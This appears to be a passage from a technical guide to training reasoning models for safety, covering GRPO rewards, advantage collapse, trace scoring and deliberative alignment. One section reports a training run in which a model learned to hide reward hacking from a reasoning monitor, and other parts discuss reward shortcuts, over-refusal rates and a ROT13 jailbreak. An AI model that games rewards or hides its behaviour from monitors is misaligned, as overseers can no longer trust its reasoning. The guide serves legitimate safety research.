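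3. **Acting on the assessment:** for a harmful prompt, a fixed sentence stating that the request needs no further consideration; for a harmless one, the rest of R1's trace and its answer.

The harmful examples stop there, without a final answer. On the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, this training cut the average harmful-response rate over two sets of plain requests and four sets of jailbreaks from 83.5% to 4.8%. On the same tests, training on STAR-1 gave a rate of 17.6%, and training on the full SafeChain dataset gave 71.6%. Since AltTrain's prompts came from SafeChain, the gap between AltTrain and SafeChain must come from the responses.

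To find out what each part contributes, In and colleagues removed them one at a time. Without the assessment, the harmful-response rate rose from 4.8% to 15.6% on the 8-billion-parameter model and from 14.3% to 31.5% on the 7-billion-parameter one. This partly supports their argument, but both models were still far safer than before training, so much of the benefit comes from learning to stop. The case for the opening sentence is weaker, because removing it made both models safer and lowered reasoning scores on only one of them.

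AltTrain is also very sensitive to the number of harmless examples. With none, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 2.3% of harmful requests but refused 84.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts. With 100, it gave harmful answers to 14.3% and refused 31.6%. With 500, it refused only 2% of harmless prompts, but its harmful-response rate rose to 73.4%, close to its rate before fine-tuning, possibly because the harmless examples contain R1's full reasoning and are many times longer than the harmful ones, so they can dominate the training. Enlarging the whole dataset worked better than changing the mix. With 3,000 examples, the same model refused 2.4% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 10.4% of harmful requests.

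## How to train with a safety reward

Each round of reinforcement learning has five steps:

1. Choose a batch of prompts, some harmful and some harmless.
2. Have the model write several rollouts for each prompt. Published safety runs often use four or eight. The sampling must be random enough for the rollouts to differ.
3. Score every rollout, usually with a judge model or another automatic grader.
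4. Turn each score into an advantage, a number for how much better or worse the rollout did than expected.
5. Adjust the model's parameters so that rollouts with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The next round starts from the updated model.

A model trained with a safety reward can become safer than the model that grades it. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model, to grade responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Training raised the share of test prompts that the DeepSeek model answered safely from 52.6% to 97.5%, although the grader answered only 72.5% of them safely. Recognising a harmful answer seems easier than never giving one. Small graders make more mistakes, though. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen2.5-7B's scores differed from human scores by 0.28 on average, and GPT-4o's by 0.16. Written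 guidelines for each prompt, listing what a good response should contain, reduced these errors to 0.20 and 0.10.

### From scores to advantages

Algorithms differ mainly in the fourth step. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network to predict the score and compares the actual score with the prediction. GRPO avoids training this network by comparing each rollout's score with those of the other rollouts for the same prompt. REINFORCE++, which Jia and colleagues chose for their safety training, does not need a second network either.

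For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, GRPO gives rollout $i$ the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. Programs usually add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose two of eight rollouts decline the earlier request for a plan to steal card details, and six supply the plan. The judge gives each safe rollout a reward of 1 and each unsafe one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each safe rollout has an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each unsafe one has $(0-0.25)/0.433\approx-0.58$.

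The advantages in a group sum to zero, so each rollout with the rarer outcome gets an advantage of larger magnitude. A single safe rollout among eight would get +2.65, and a single unsafe one among eight would get −2.65. GRPO therefore gives large weight to rare refusals early in training and to rare unsafe rollouts later.

To update the model, GRPO maximizes

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

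The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the model generated the rollout. Clipping this ratio limits how far one batch can move the model. If $\epsilon=0.2$, raising the probability of a token in a safe rollout by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further. The last term is the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

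Dividing by the rollout's length, $|y_i|$, gives every rollout the same total weight, so a token in a 200-token refusal gets ten times the weight of a token in a 2,000-token response with the same advantage. As a side effect, this favours shorter responses over equally safe longer ones.

### Why harmful prompts alone lead to refusing everything

The simplest plan is to collect harmful prompts and reward safe answers. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried this while developing TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), a training recipe from Carnegie Mellon University. The reward soon reached its maximum and the responses became much shorter. The model also started refusing harmless and ambiguous requests.

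A model trained with a safety reward can learn shortcuts that require no reasoning about the request, because many different responses to a harmful prompt are safe. If the prompt asks how to make a Molotov cocktail, a careful explanation of the danger earns the full safety score, but so does a bare apology, a remark that cocktails are sweet, or a blank answer. Mathematics is less prone to such shortcuts because a problem usually has one correct answer, and better performance there tends to come with longer responses.

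TARS therefore mixes three kinds of prompt. Kim and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model light supervised fine-tuning to teach it the reasoning format, then ran GRPO on 2,000 prompts with eight rollouts each.

| Prompts | Source | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | WildJailbreak, the Aegis content-safety dataset, and an automated search for prompts that the fine-tuned model handled badly | A harmless answer |
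| Harmless | UltraFeedback, a collection of ordinary instructions | A helpful answer |
| Ambiguous | OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look toxic | A helpful answer |

The reward for a response is

$$r=f\cdot\begin{cases}s & \text{for a harmful prompt}\\ \sigma(g) & \text{for a harmless or ambiguous one.}\end{cases}$$

- The format check $f$ is 1 if the response contains the markers that open and close the reasoning trace, in the right order, and 0 if it doesn't.
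- The safety score $s$ comes from a moderation classifier, which rates the final answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as harassment, hate, violence and sexual content. If the highest rating $m$ is below 0.1, then $s=1$. Otherwise $s=1-m$.
- The helpfulness score $g$ comes from a general reward model that grades how well the answer carries out the request. The function $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

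An answer to a harmful prompt gets a reward of 1 if its highest rating is 0.05, and 0.6 if its highest rating is 0.4. Either answer would get 0 if the closing marker were missing. The threshold of 0.1 lets the model try different safe answers without losing reward over tiny differences in the classifier's ratings. However, the reward is only as reliable as those ratings. Calm, technical instructions for committing fraud might get low ratings for hate and violence, and so a high reward.

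Under this scheme, a blank answer to a harmful prompt still earns the full reward if the format is right. The harmless and ambiguous prompts discourage blank answers, because leaving them blank or refusing them gets a low helpfulness score. To score well on the whole mix, the model has to tell the types of prompt apart.

Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. Larger shares made the models safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests and write shorter traces. Adding ambiguous prompts reduced refusals without making the models less safe. The model trained on an equal mix of harmful and other prompts still varied the length of its reasoning with the request. On SORRY-Bench, its traces averaged 290 tokens for requests to write hate speech and 457 for requests for advice that a professional should give, where the right response is less obvious.

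The researchers also tried using the helpfulness model to grade the harmful prompts. The resulting models had much the same trade-off between safety and refusals, but covered a narrower range. So the main advantage of separate rewards is that a developer can choose a safer or more permissive model by changing the mix.

Separate rewards do require correct labels. If the training data lists a harmless prompt as harmful, the model gets full marks for refusing it.

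Two later methods support treating harmless prompts separately. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without prompts that look harmful but aren't, it refused an average of 47.7% of the harmless requests in three tests. Adding such prompts, with rewards for recognising and answering them, reduced this to 22.3%. The share of harmful requests it handled safely fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

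*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious reward for harmless prompts. A reward model scores each response for safety, usefulness and honesty, and the reward is the safety score or the average of all three, whichever is lower. A needless refusal with scores of 0.95, 0.20 and 0.80 would get 0.65, so a high safety score alone is not enough for a high reward. The paper also applies an extra KL penalty to harmless prompts only, which keeps the model close to its old behaviour on them while leaving it freer to change on harmful ones. With both measures, the trained Qwen3-8B refused 1.2% of harmless XSTest prompts. It refused 7.8% without the special reward and 6.6% without the extra penalty.

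### When every rollout is unsafe

Even with a good reward, GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout gets the same score. Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens by running ordinary GRPO on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with harmful prompts and a reward of 1 or 0. In half of the groups, all eight rollouts were unsafe, so every advantage was zero, which Chen and colleagues call advantage collapse. Eight safe rollouts also give zero advantages, but in that case the model has little left to learn.

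Let $p$ be the chance that one rollout is safe. If the rollouts are independent, all $G$ are safe with probability $p^G$ and all are unsafe with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance of a mixed group, which is the only kind that gives a useful comparison, is

$$P_{\text{mix}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

| Chance that one rollout is safe | Mixed groups with 4 rollouts | With 8 rollouts | With 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
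| 50% | 88% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% |
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% |

GRPO learns fastest from prompts that the model already handles safely about half the time, and slowest from the ones it handles worst. Larger groups help but take more compute. If the model has a 1% chance of responding safely to a prompt, a developer would need 69 rollouts to have an even chance of getting both safe and unsafe responses in the group.

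The outlook for difficult prompts is a little better than these numbers suggest. When one safe response appears in an otherwise unsafe group of eight, it gets an advantage of +2.65, so the model learns a lot from it. Training on easier prompts also changes the parameters the model uses for difficult ones, which may raise $p$ before a mixed group appears. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that unsafe responses to difficult prompts remained common throughout ordinary GRPO training.

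Replacing the 0-or-1 reward with a finer score avoids exact ties, but GRPO can then reinforce slightly less harmful answers as strongly as it would reinforce refusals. Suppose all eight rollouts are harmful, four with a reward of 0.10 and four with 0.12. The mean is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as in a group of four safe and four unsafe rollouts with rewards of 1 and 0.

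One remedy is to choose prompts of moderate difficulty. Before RL begins, Sun and colleagues sample several responses to each candidate prompt and define its difficulty $d$ as 1 minus the average reward. They discard the easiest tenth and draw from the rest with weights proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-d^*)^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

where $d^*$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the remaining difficulties. A prompt one standard deviation from the mean has 61% of the maximum weight, and one two standard deviations away has 14%. In their comparison, training on these prompts converged and training on randomly chosen ones did not. The drawback is that the model gets less practice on the prompts where it is least safe.

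Chen and colleagues also select among the rollouts. They pair the rollout with the highest advantage with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, then drop the quarter of the pairs with the smallest gaps. In a group of eight, this removes two rollouts whose scores were close to average. Without this step, their full method's average error on Qwen3-8B rose from 1.9% to 5.4%, by the same measure that Lee and colleagues use. But keeping only one pair in four generally gave worse results than using every rollout.

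Selecting rollouts for contrast can't help when all of them are equally unsafe. In Chen and colleagues' tests, general-purpose remedies for weak advantages did not improve on ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO reduced Qwen3-8B's average error from 19.6% to 15.5%, while three variants designed for other kinds of training, NGRPO, GDPO and MDP-GRPO, left it at 16.1% to 16.5%. Chen and colleagues get around the lack of contrast by combining the RL step with supervised fine-tuning on a safe reference answer.

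### How an entropy bonus can make unsafe answers more varied

A group with zero advantages can still change the model if the objective includes other terms, such as the KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Some developers add an entropy bonus to keep the model exploring. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible responses, so the bonus rewards variety whether or not the responses are safe.

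Chen and colleagues worked out what these two terms do to a prompt for which every response within the model's reach is unsafe. Let $q(y)$ be the starting model's probability of response $y$ and $p(y)$ the new probability. With zero advantages, training maximizes

$$-\lambda_{\text{KL}}\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\;-\;\lambda_H\sum_y p(y)\log p(y),$$

where $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ set the strength of the penalty and the bonus. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives

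$$p(y)\propto q(y)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_H}.$$

If both strengths are positive, $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, which makes the distribution flatter. Suppose the model gives one harmful answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. With equal strengths, $\alpha=0.5$, and the new probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the old ones, which gives 75% and 25%. The answers are more varied but all still harmful.

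Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern, which they call unsafe diversification. On difficult prompts, the share of unsafe responses stayed high while their meanings became more diverse. Greater variety could make training harder, because penalising one harmful response then affects a smaller part of the model's behaviour, but it doesn't make any single response more dangerous.

The derivation assumes that no safe response is within reach, and the result can change if one is. If the example also includes a refusal with a probability of 1%, and the two harmful answers are scaled down to 89.1% and 9.9%, the same flattening raises the refusal to about 7%. The chance that a group of eight responses contains both refusals and harmful answers then rises from 8% to 46%. Depending on the model and the prompt, an entropy bonus can therefore help the model find a rare refusal, as its supporters intend,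 or only spread probability among harmful answers.

The problem also depends on the settings, which vary widely between published runs.

| Training run | Rollouts per prompt | Strength of KL penalty | Strength of entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (TARS) | 8 | 0.001 | None listed |
| Sun and colleagues (SAVeR², models up to 14 billion parameters) | 4 | 0.001 | None |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

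Without an entropy bonus, $\alpha=1$ and the formula returns the starting model's distribution. A group whose advantages are all zero then pulls the model gently back towards its original answers, including harmful ones, without making them more varied. Chen and colleagues also used a KL penalty a thousand times as strong as in the other two runs, which may have slowed their ordinary GRPO runs. Unsafe diversification is therefore a reason to check the training code for an entropy bonus, but it isn't a general property of GRPO. Advantage collapse can occur whatever these settings are.

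### Whether to score the reasoning trace

TARS uses an outcome reward, which scores only the final answer. Jia and colleagues also score the reasoning trace, as do Chen and colleagues. This choice can reverse what the model learns from a single rollout, as in the earlier group of four responses to the request for a theft plan.

| Rollout | Reward for the answer only | Advantage | Reward for trace and answer | Advantage |
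|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan supplied | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Plan supplied | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Clean refusal | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Methods in trace, then refusal | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |

If the judge reads the trace too, the rollout that lists the methods becomes less likely instead of more likely.

Safer traces also tend to go with safer answers. *SafeRBench* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning safety, includes a score for how well a trace recognises the intent behind a request. Across models, this score had a correlation of about −0.95 with the level of risk in the answers. This doesn't show that improving the traces would improve the answers, because developers who put more work into safety may get better results on both.

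Sun and colleagues argue that ordinary RL makes answers safe without doing the same for the traces. They trained three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with PPO and GRPO, using a single signal for whether the response was safe, and compared them with SAVeR². Their method uses four scores of equal weight:

- a safety-reasoning score, half for identifying every risk in the request and half for keeping harmful details out of the trace;
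- a harmlessness score, which the paper describes as covering the whole response, although the printed grading prompt includes only the answer;
- a consistency score for agreement between the trace and the answer;
- a usefulness score for constructive advice alongside a refusal.

The test was the 2,000-prompt benchmark introduced in *Beyond Safe Answers* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). In each cell below, the first figure is the share of safe answers and the second is the share of traces that identified every risk correctly.

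| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% / 11.0% | 71.8% / 24.6% | 85.1% / 38.4% |
| PPO | 94.8% / 23.4% | 97.4% / 46.0% | 98.3% / 12.3% |
| GRPO | 93.0% / 26.6% | 98.8% / 27.3% | 99.9% / 40.9% |
| SAVeR² | 95.8% / 30.6% | 98.9% / 77.9% | 99.8% / 76.3% |

GRPO made nearly all the answers safe but barely changed the traces of the two larger models. PPO's results were erratic, improving clearly at 7 billion parameters and declining sharply at 14 billion. SAVeR² did much better on traces at both sizes, but only slightly better on the smallest model.

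GRPO's 27.3% is the share of traces that analyzed the risks correctly. The other 72.7% contained an incomplete or mistaken analysis, but not necessarily dangerous information. Zheng and colleagues count a trace as correct only if it identifies all the risks, so a trace fails if it notices only one of two illegal services in a request, even if it refuses. A trace can also fail by treating a harmless part of the request as dangerous. They also chose difficult prompts, keeping only those on which at least three of five reasoning models had shown such faults.

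The comparison also favours SAVeR², because half of its safety-reasoning score is for identifying every risk, which is almost exactly what the benchmark measures. It isn't a clean test of outcome rewards either, because the PPO and GRPO runs may have used the trace as well as the answer. Sun and colleagues describe the single signals in earlier RL methods as covering both. If these runs did too, the comparison would show that a single overall reward gives the model too little guidance about its reasoning.

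Better evidence comes from removing the safety-reasoning score while keeping the other three. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this lowered the benchmark's combined score for traces and answers from 78.0 to 52.1. The share of safe responses also fell, from 99.6% to 93.7% on StrongREJECT and from 98.4% to 89.6% on WildJailbreak, so scoring the reasoning made the answers safer too in this setting.

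### When a penalty changes only the words

Scoring a trace can go wrong, as it did in a run at Google described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). A penalty for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without properly doing the task, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The reward hacking did not involve answering harmful requests.

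Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. The model learned to write less about hacking without hacking less. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

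In a comparable run where the scorer couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking. Hacking might have risen without the penalty, since RL can reinforce any shortcut that earns a high score.

The results from Google and SAVeR² are compatible. Sun and colleagues' experiments show that a reward can produce fuller risk analyses and, at least in their tests, safer answers. Google's run shows that pressure on a trace can also remove the signs of a behaviour without stopping the behaviour. The SAVeR² scores can't show whether the risk analysis guides the model's decision or merely accompanies it. That doubt is reasonable because Ri and colleagues found that a model's internal state at the first token of the trace already predicts fairly well whether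 it will refuse.

The incentives also differ. In Google's run, the model could still earn a high task score with a hack it didn't mention. A model trained with SAVeR² gains little by hiding a plan to comply with a harmful request, because the judge also grades the answer and should give a harmful one a low score. The danger is harmful answers that the judge fails to recognise. A plan stated openly in the trace might be the best clue to such an answer, and penalising the trace teaches the model to leave the plan out.

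How much this matters depends on who reads the traces. If an open-weight model lists theft methods in its trace, the list does harm even if the answer is a refusal, which is a strong reason to score the trace. A company that hides traces from users and monitors them for signs of bad behaviour has more to lose by scoring them. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

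Li and colleagues name two failures that a developer has to weigh. In a leak, unsafe reasoning comes before a safe-looking answer, and in an escape, harmless-looking reasoning comes before an unsafe answer. An outcome reward penalises escapes that the judge catches, but it doesn't penalise leaks. Scoring the trace reduces leaks but could make the remaining escapes harder to notice. A developer can check for this as Google did, by training one model with the trace visible to the scorer and another with it hidden, then comparing how often each gives a harmful answer after a trace that contains no warning of it.

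## Using both methods together

Developers who use both methods usually fine-tune first and apply RL afterwards. RL can only strengthen safe responses that the model already sometimes produces, and fine-tuning makes them more common. If fine-tuning raises the chance of a safe response to a prompt from 1% to 20%, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both safe and unsafe responses rises from 8% to 83%, which gives GRPO differences in reward to learn from.

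RL then corrects mistakes that fine-tuning never shows the model, such as the security-tester excuse turning up halfway through an otherwise careful trace.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI used this order to train its o-series models. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give that model safety-related prompts together with the text of the relevant safety policy, and have it write traces and answers. A reward model that can also read the policy filters the results. Then delete the policy from the prompts.
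3. Fine-tune the model on the remaining examples. Their traces refer to the policy, so the model learns what the policy contains and how to apply it.
4. Run RL on safety prompts, with the same reward model scoring the responses.

No person writes or labels the traces or answers. Because the finished model has learned the rules in training, as with STAR-1, OpenAI doesn't need to put pages of policy into every conversation. In OpenAI's example, a user asks how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website. The user writes the question in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its trace, o1 decodes the question, notes that the user is trying to trick it, restates the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

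OpenAI calls using fine-tuning and RL together a combination of process-based and outcome-based supervision. Fine-tuning teaches the model how to reason, and RL rewards it for results. One weakness is that the same reward model filters the fine-tuning data and scores the outputs during RL, so a kind of harm it fails to detect can get through both stages.

OpenAI's researchers ran ablation studies, which remove or change parts of a method to see what each contributes. According to the summary in the paper's introduction, reprinted in *LLMs之o3*, supervising the reasoning process gives the model "a strong prior", and outcome-based RL then refines its safety reasoning. This supports the usual order, but the summary doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each stage.

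It is less certain whether the model needs to learn the rules themselves. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that putting safety rules directly into the training data did not help. The benefit of OpenAI's examples may come from practice at assessing requests rather than from memorising a policy. AltTrain's results are consistent with this, since its examples made models much safer with a one-sentence assessment of harm and no policy.

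### The same two stages in GPT-5

OpenAI kept the two stages for GPT-5 in 2025 but changed what the model learns in them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains the change with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more malicious, because OpenAI had trained it to judge the user's apparent intent, which is easy to disguise.

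In the new fine-tuning stage, the examples teach the model to choose among three responses: a full answer, general guidance without usable detail, or a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the RL stage, two reward models read the prompt and the final answer. One gives a safety score $s$ and the other a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r = h\cdot s.$$

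Helpfulness includes useful alternatives as well as direct answers. If a model responds to a dangerous request with complete instructions, $h=1$ and $s=0$, so the reward is 0. A bare refusal with $h=0.1$ and $s=1$ gets 0.1, and a refusal that points the user to something useful, with $h=0.7$, gets 0.7. TARS would give both refusals the maximum reward, because its reward for harmful prompts does not count helpfulness. Multiplying the scores removes much of the incentive to refuse without explanation.

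Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The version trained with safe completions was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on plainly malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, its average helpfulness was more than a point higher on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that gain was nearly guaranteed, because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest grade and the new training discourages bare refusals. The experiment also changed both the supervised fine-tuning examples and the reinforcement learning reward, so it can't separate their effects.

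### What remains after both stages

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried a version of OpenAI's procedure on open models. Seven reasoning models with up to 70 billion parameters acted as teachers. They read safety policies and wrote responses to the roughly 41,000 prompts from which the thousand in STAR-1 were chosen. Six ordinary chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters learned from these responses through fine-tuning and then GRPO. In OpenAI's version, the model learns from its own responses instead.

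Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses, but their students were not reliably safer, even after RL. A small teacher could also seriously damage a student's other abilities. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 48% to 57% lower on general tests after learning from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. A developer therefore can't choose a teacher based only on how safe its own responses are.

The researchers then sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt from the fine-tuned students. For a significant fraction of the prompts that had drawn a harmful response on a single try, more than half of the eight responses were safe. These prompts are well suited to RL because nearly every group of rollouts would include both safe and unsafe responses. The unsafe responses were also closer to the student's original chat model, with a lower average KL divergence from it and a more similar internal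 state at the last token.

Pathmanathan and Huang used this pattern to choose among responses. From eight responses to each prompt, they kept the one whose final internal state was least like the original model's. Compared with picking a response at random, this lowered the harmful-response rate after fine-tuning by 28% on DAN (a set of jailbreaks), 31% on WildJailbreak and 35% on StrongREJECT. After GRPO, it lowered the rates by 22%, 35% and 48%, respectively.

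If RL had removed the old behaviour, selection would have had few harmful responses left to filter out. The two stages together therefore seem to make harmful responses rarer without removing the tendency to give them. The evidence for where that tendency comes from is weaker. A response that discusses safety at length will differ from the original chat model's responses whatever the cause, so the measure may only be detecting safety reasoning. Llama-Guard-3 also filtered the examples, supplied the RL reward and scored the test responses, so the results could miss harm that it doesn't recognise. Selection also requires generating eight responses for every answer, and when applied after fine-tuning it lowered scores by 11% on general knowledge and 8% on school mathematics.

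### How much to fine-tune before RL

More fine-tuning makes safe responses more common, but it can also make the model's responses to each prompt more alike. Suppose a fine-tuned model responds safely to harmful prompts 70% of the time. If the chance is 70% on every prompt, about 94% of groups of eight responses will contain both safe and unsafe ones. If the model instead always refuses 70% of the prompts and always complies with the rest, the average is the same, but no group will be mixed and GRPO will learn nothing.

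Kim and colleagues kept the first stage of TARS light for this reason. They had DeepSeek-R1 write four responses to each of 1,000 harmful prompts and removed those with an empty trace, which left about 3,600. They did not require the rest to be perfectly safe, because this stage was meant to teach the form of reasoning and RL would then select for safe outcomes. They trained for three epochs, or passes through the data, at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$. They found that stopping early and using a low learning rate kept responses more varied, which made the later RL more effective.

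The "light" training here still took about 675 updates (three passes through 3,600 examples in batches of 16), compared with about 40 for STAR-1. Some of the 675 updates went toward teaching a chat model the reasoning format, so a model that already reasons may need far fewer.

SAVeR² uses a nearly minimal supervised warm-up. Sun and colleagues took 100 harmful prompts from STAR-1 and had a stronger model write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. The trace assesses the request and explains its malicious intent, and the answer refuses and offers safe alternatives. They trained on these examples for one pass at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, with a batch size of 128, so all 100 fit into a single update.

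The table gives the share of plain StrongREJECT requests that each DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model handled safely. The middle column covers a model that was only fine-tuned, presumably the one the warm-up produced.

| Model size | Before training | Fine-tuning only | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 32.9% | 89.5% | 99.4% |
| 7 billion | 52.1% | 56.9% | 99.0% |
| 14 billion | 76.7% | 77.3% | 100% |

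For the two larger models, nearly all of the improvement came during RL. The smallest model improved almost entirely during the supervised warm-up, which is hard to explain if the warm-up was only one small update. The warm-up's reported length needs confirmation before anyone relies on one that short.

These results suggest checking the model between fine-tuning and RL, though they don't give a single correct amount of fine-tuning. A developer can sample eight responses to each training prompt and count the groups that contain both safe and unsafe responses. If most groups are entirely unsafe, the model needs more or better fine-tuning examples, and if most are entirely safe, RL needs harder prompts.

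### Imitating a safe answer during RL

Chen and colleagues combine the two methods within each update instead of running one after the other. For every harmful prompt, their method, Beacon, adds a fine-tuning term to the GRPO objective:

$$J(\theta)=J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,\,y^*_{<t}).$$

Here $y^*$ is a safe reference response with $T$ tokens, including its trace, and $y^*_{<t}$ is the part before token $t$. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the experiments. The reference responses came from ThinkSafe's training data.

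If all eight rollouts supply the plan for stealing card details, GRPO's comparison of them has no effect, but the new term still makes the reference refusal more likely. Once refusals appear among the rollouts, GRPO can reinforce them too.

Beacon also drops the rollouts with the least contrast, uses a separate reward for harmless prompts, and applies an extra KL penalty to those prompts, as described earlier. On Qwen3-8B, the average error was 15.52% after GRPO alone, 12.49% after fine-tuning followed by GRPO, and 1.88% after Beacon. The ranking doesn't depend on using Llama-Guard-3 as the judge, since Beacon's error was also lower than GRPO's when graded by GPT-6 (2.10% versus 16.45%) and by humans (1.94% versus 16.78%).

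The middle result gives little support for running the two stages in sequence. ThinkSafe, which uses fine-tuning alone, reached 4.50% in the same tests. Either the fine-tuning in the two-stage run was less effective than ThinkSafe's, or GRPO undid part of its benefit.

How much of Beacon's advantage comes from the reference answers? The ablation on Qwen3-8B gives two ways to estimate it.

| Version | Average error | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
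|---|---|---|
| GRPO with rollout filtering | 5.16% | 10.2% |
| The same, with reference answers | 2.36% | 14.4% |
| Beacon without reference answers | 4.68% | 1.6% |
| Beacon without rollout filtering | 5.42% | 1.4% |
| Beacon | 1.88% | 1.2% |

Removing the references from the full method more than doubles the error, raising it by 2.8 percentage points. But filtering alone cuts the error from 15.52% to 5.16%, about three-quarters of the total improvement. This is surprising, because filtering only drops two of every eight rollouts and can't create a safe response in a group that has none. It suggests that weak contrast within mixed groups was a bigger problem in these runs than groups with no safe rollouts at all.

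Adding references to the version with filtering appears to give the same 2.8-point benefit, but the average error of 2.36% can't be correct as printed. It is the mean of four percentages, including a 14.4% refusal rate on XSTest, so it would be at least 3.6% even if the other three were zero. Either one of the figures is wrong or that row uses a different measure, so the comparison with the full method is more reliable.

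The effect of references on the share of safe rollouts on harmful prompts is also unclear. When Chen and colleagues added references to filtering, the share rose from 24.3% to 49.7%, but when they removed references from the full method, it only fell from 50.6% to 50.4%. The full method's special reward and KL penalty apply to harmless prompts, so it isn't obvious why they should make up for missing references on harmful ones. A developer who already has safe examples loses little by including them, but should test filtering first because it needs no extra data.

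### Removing the part of a safety update that harms reasoning

Beacon combines supervised fine-tuning and RL to get a stronger safety signal. SAVeR² follows its short warm-up with RL on safety and reasoning problems together, and adds a step to stop the safety training from making the model worse at reasoning, a loss called the safety tax.

At each update, let $g_s$ be the direction in parameter space that improves safety fastest and $g_r$ the direction that improves reasoning fastest. If their inner product $\langle g_s,g_r\rangle$ is negative, a small step towards safety makes reasoning worse. Sun and colleagues then replace $g_s$ with the closest direction that doesn't conflict:

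$$\tilde g_s=g_s+c\,g_r,\qquad c=\max\!\left(0,\;-\frac{\langle g_s,g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\right).$$

If the inner product is zero or positive, nothing changes. Otherwise, the formula removes the component of $g_s$ that points against $g_r$.

For a model with only two parameters, take $g_s=(3,-4)$ and $g_r=(1,2)$. The inner product is $3-8=-5$ and $\|g_r\|^2=5$, so

$$\tilde g_s=(3,-4)+(1,2)=(4,-2).$$

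The inner product of $(4,-2)$ with $g_r$ is zero, so a small step in this direction leaves reasoning unchanged. The full update also includes the reasoning gradient. With equal weights, adding the original directions gives $(4,-2)$, so the safety part cancels all of the expected progress in reasoning. Adding the corrected direction to $g_r$ gives $(5,0)$, whose inner product with $g_r$ is 5, the same as for a step that trains reasoning alone.

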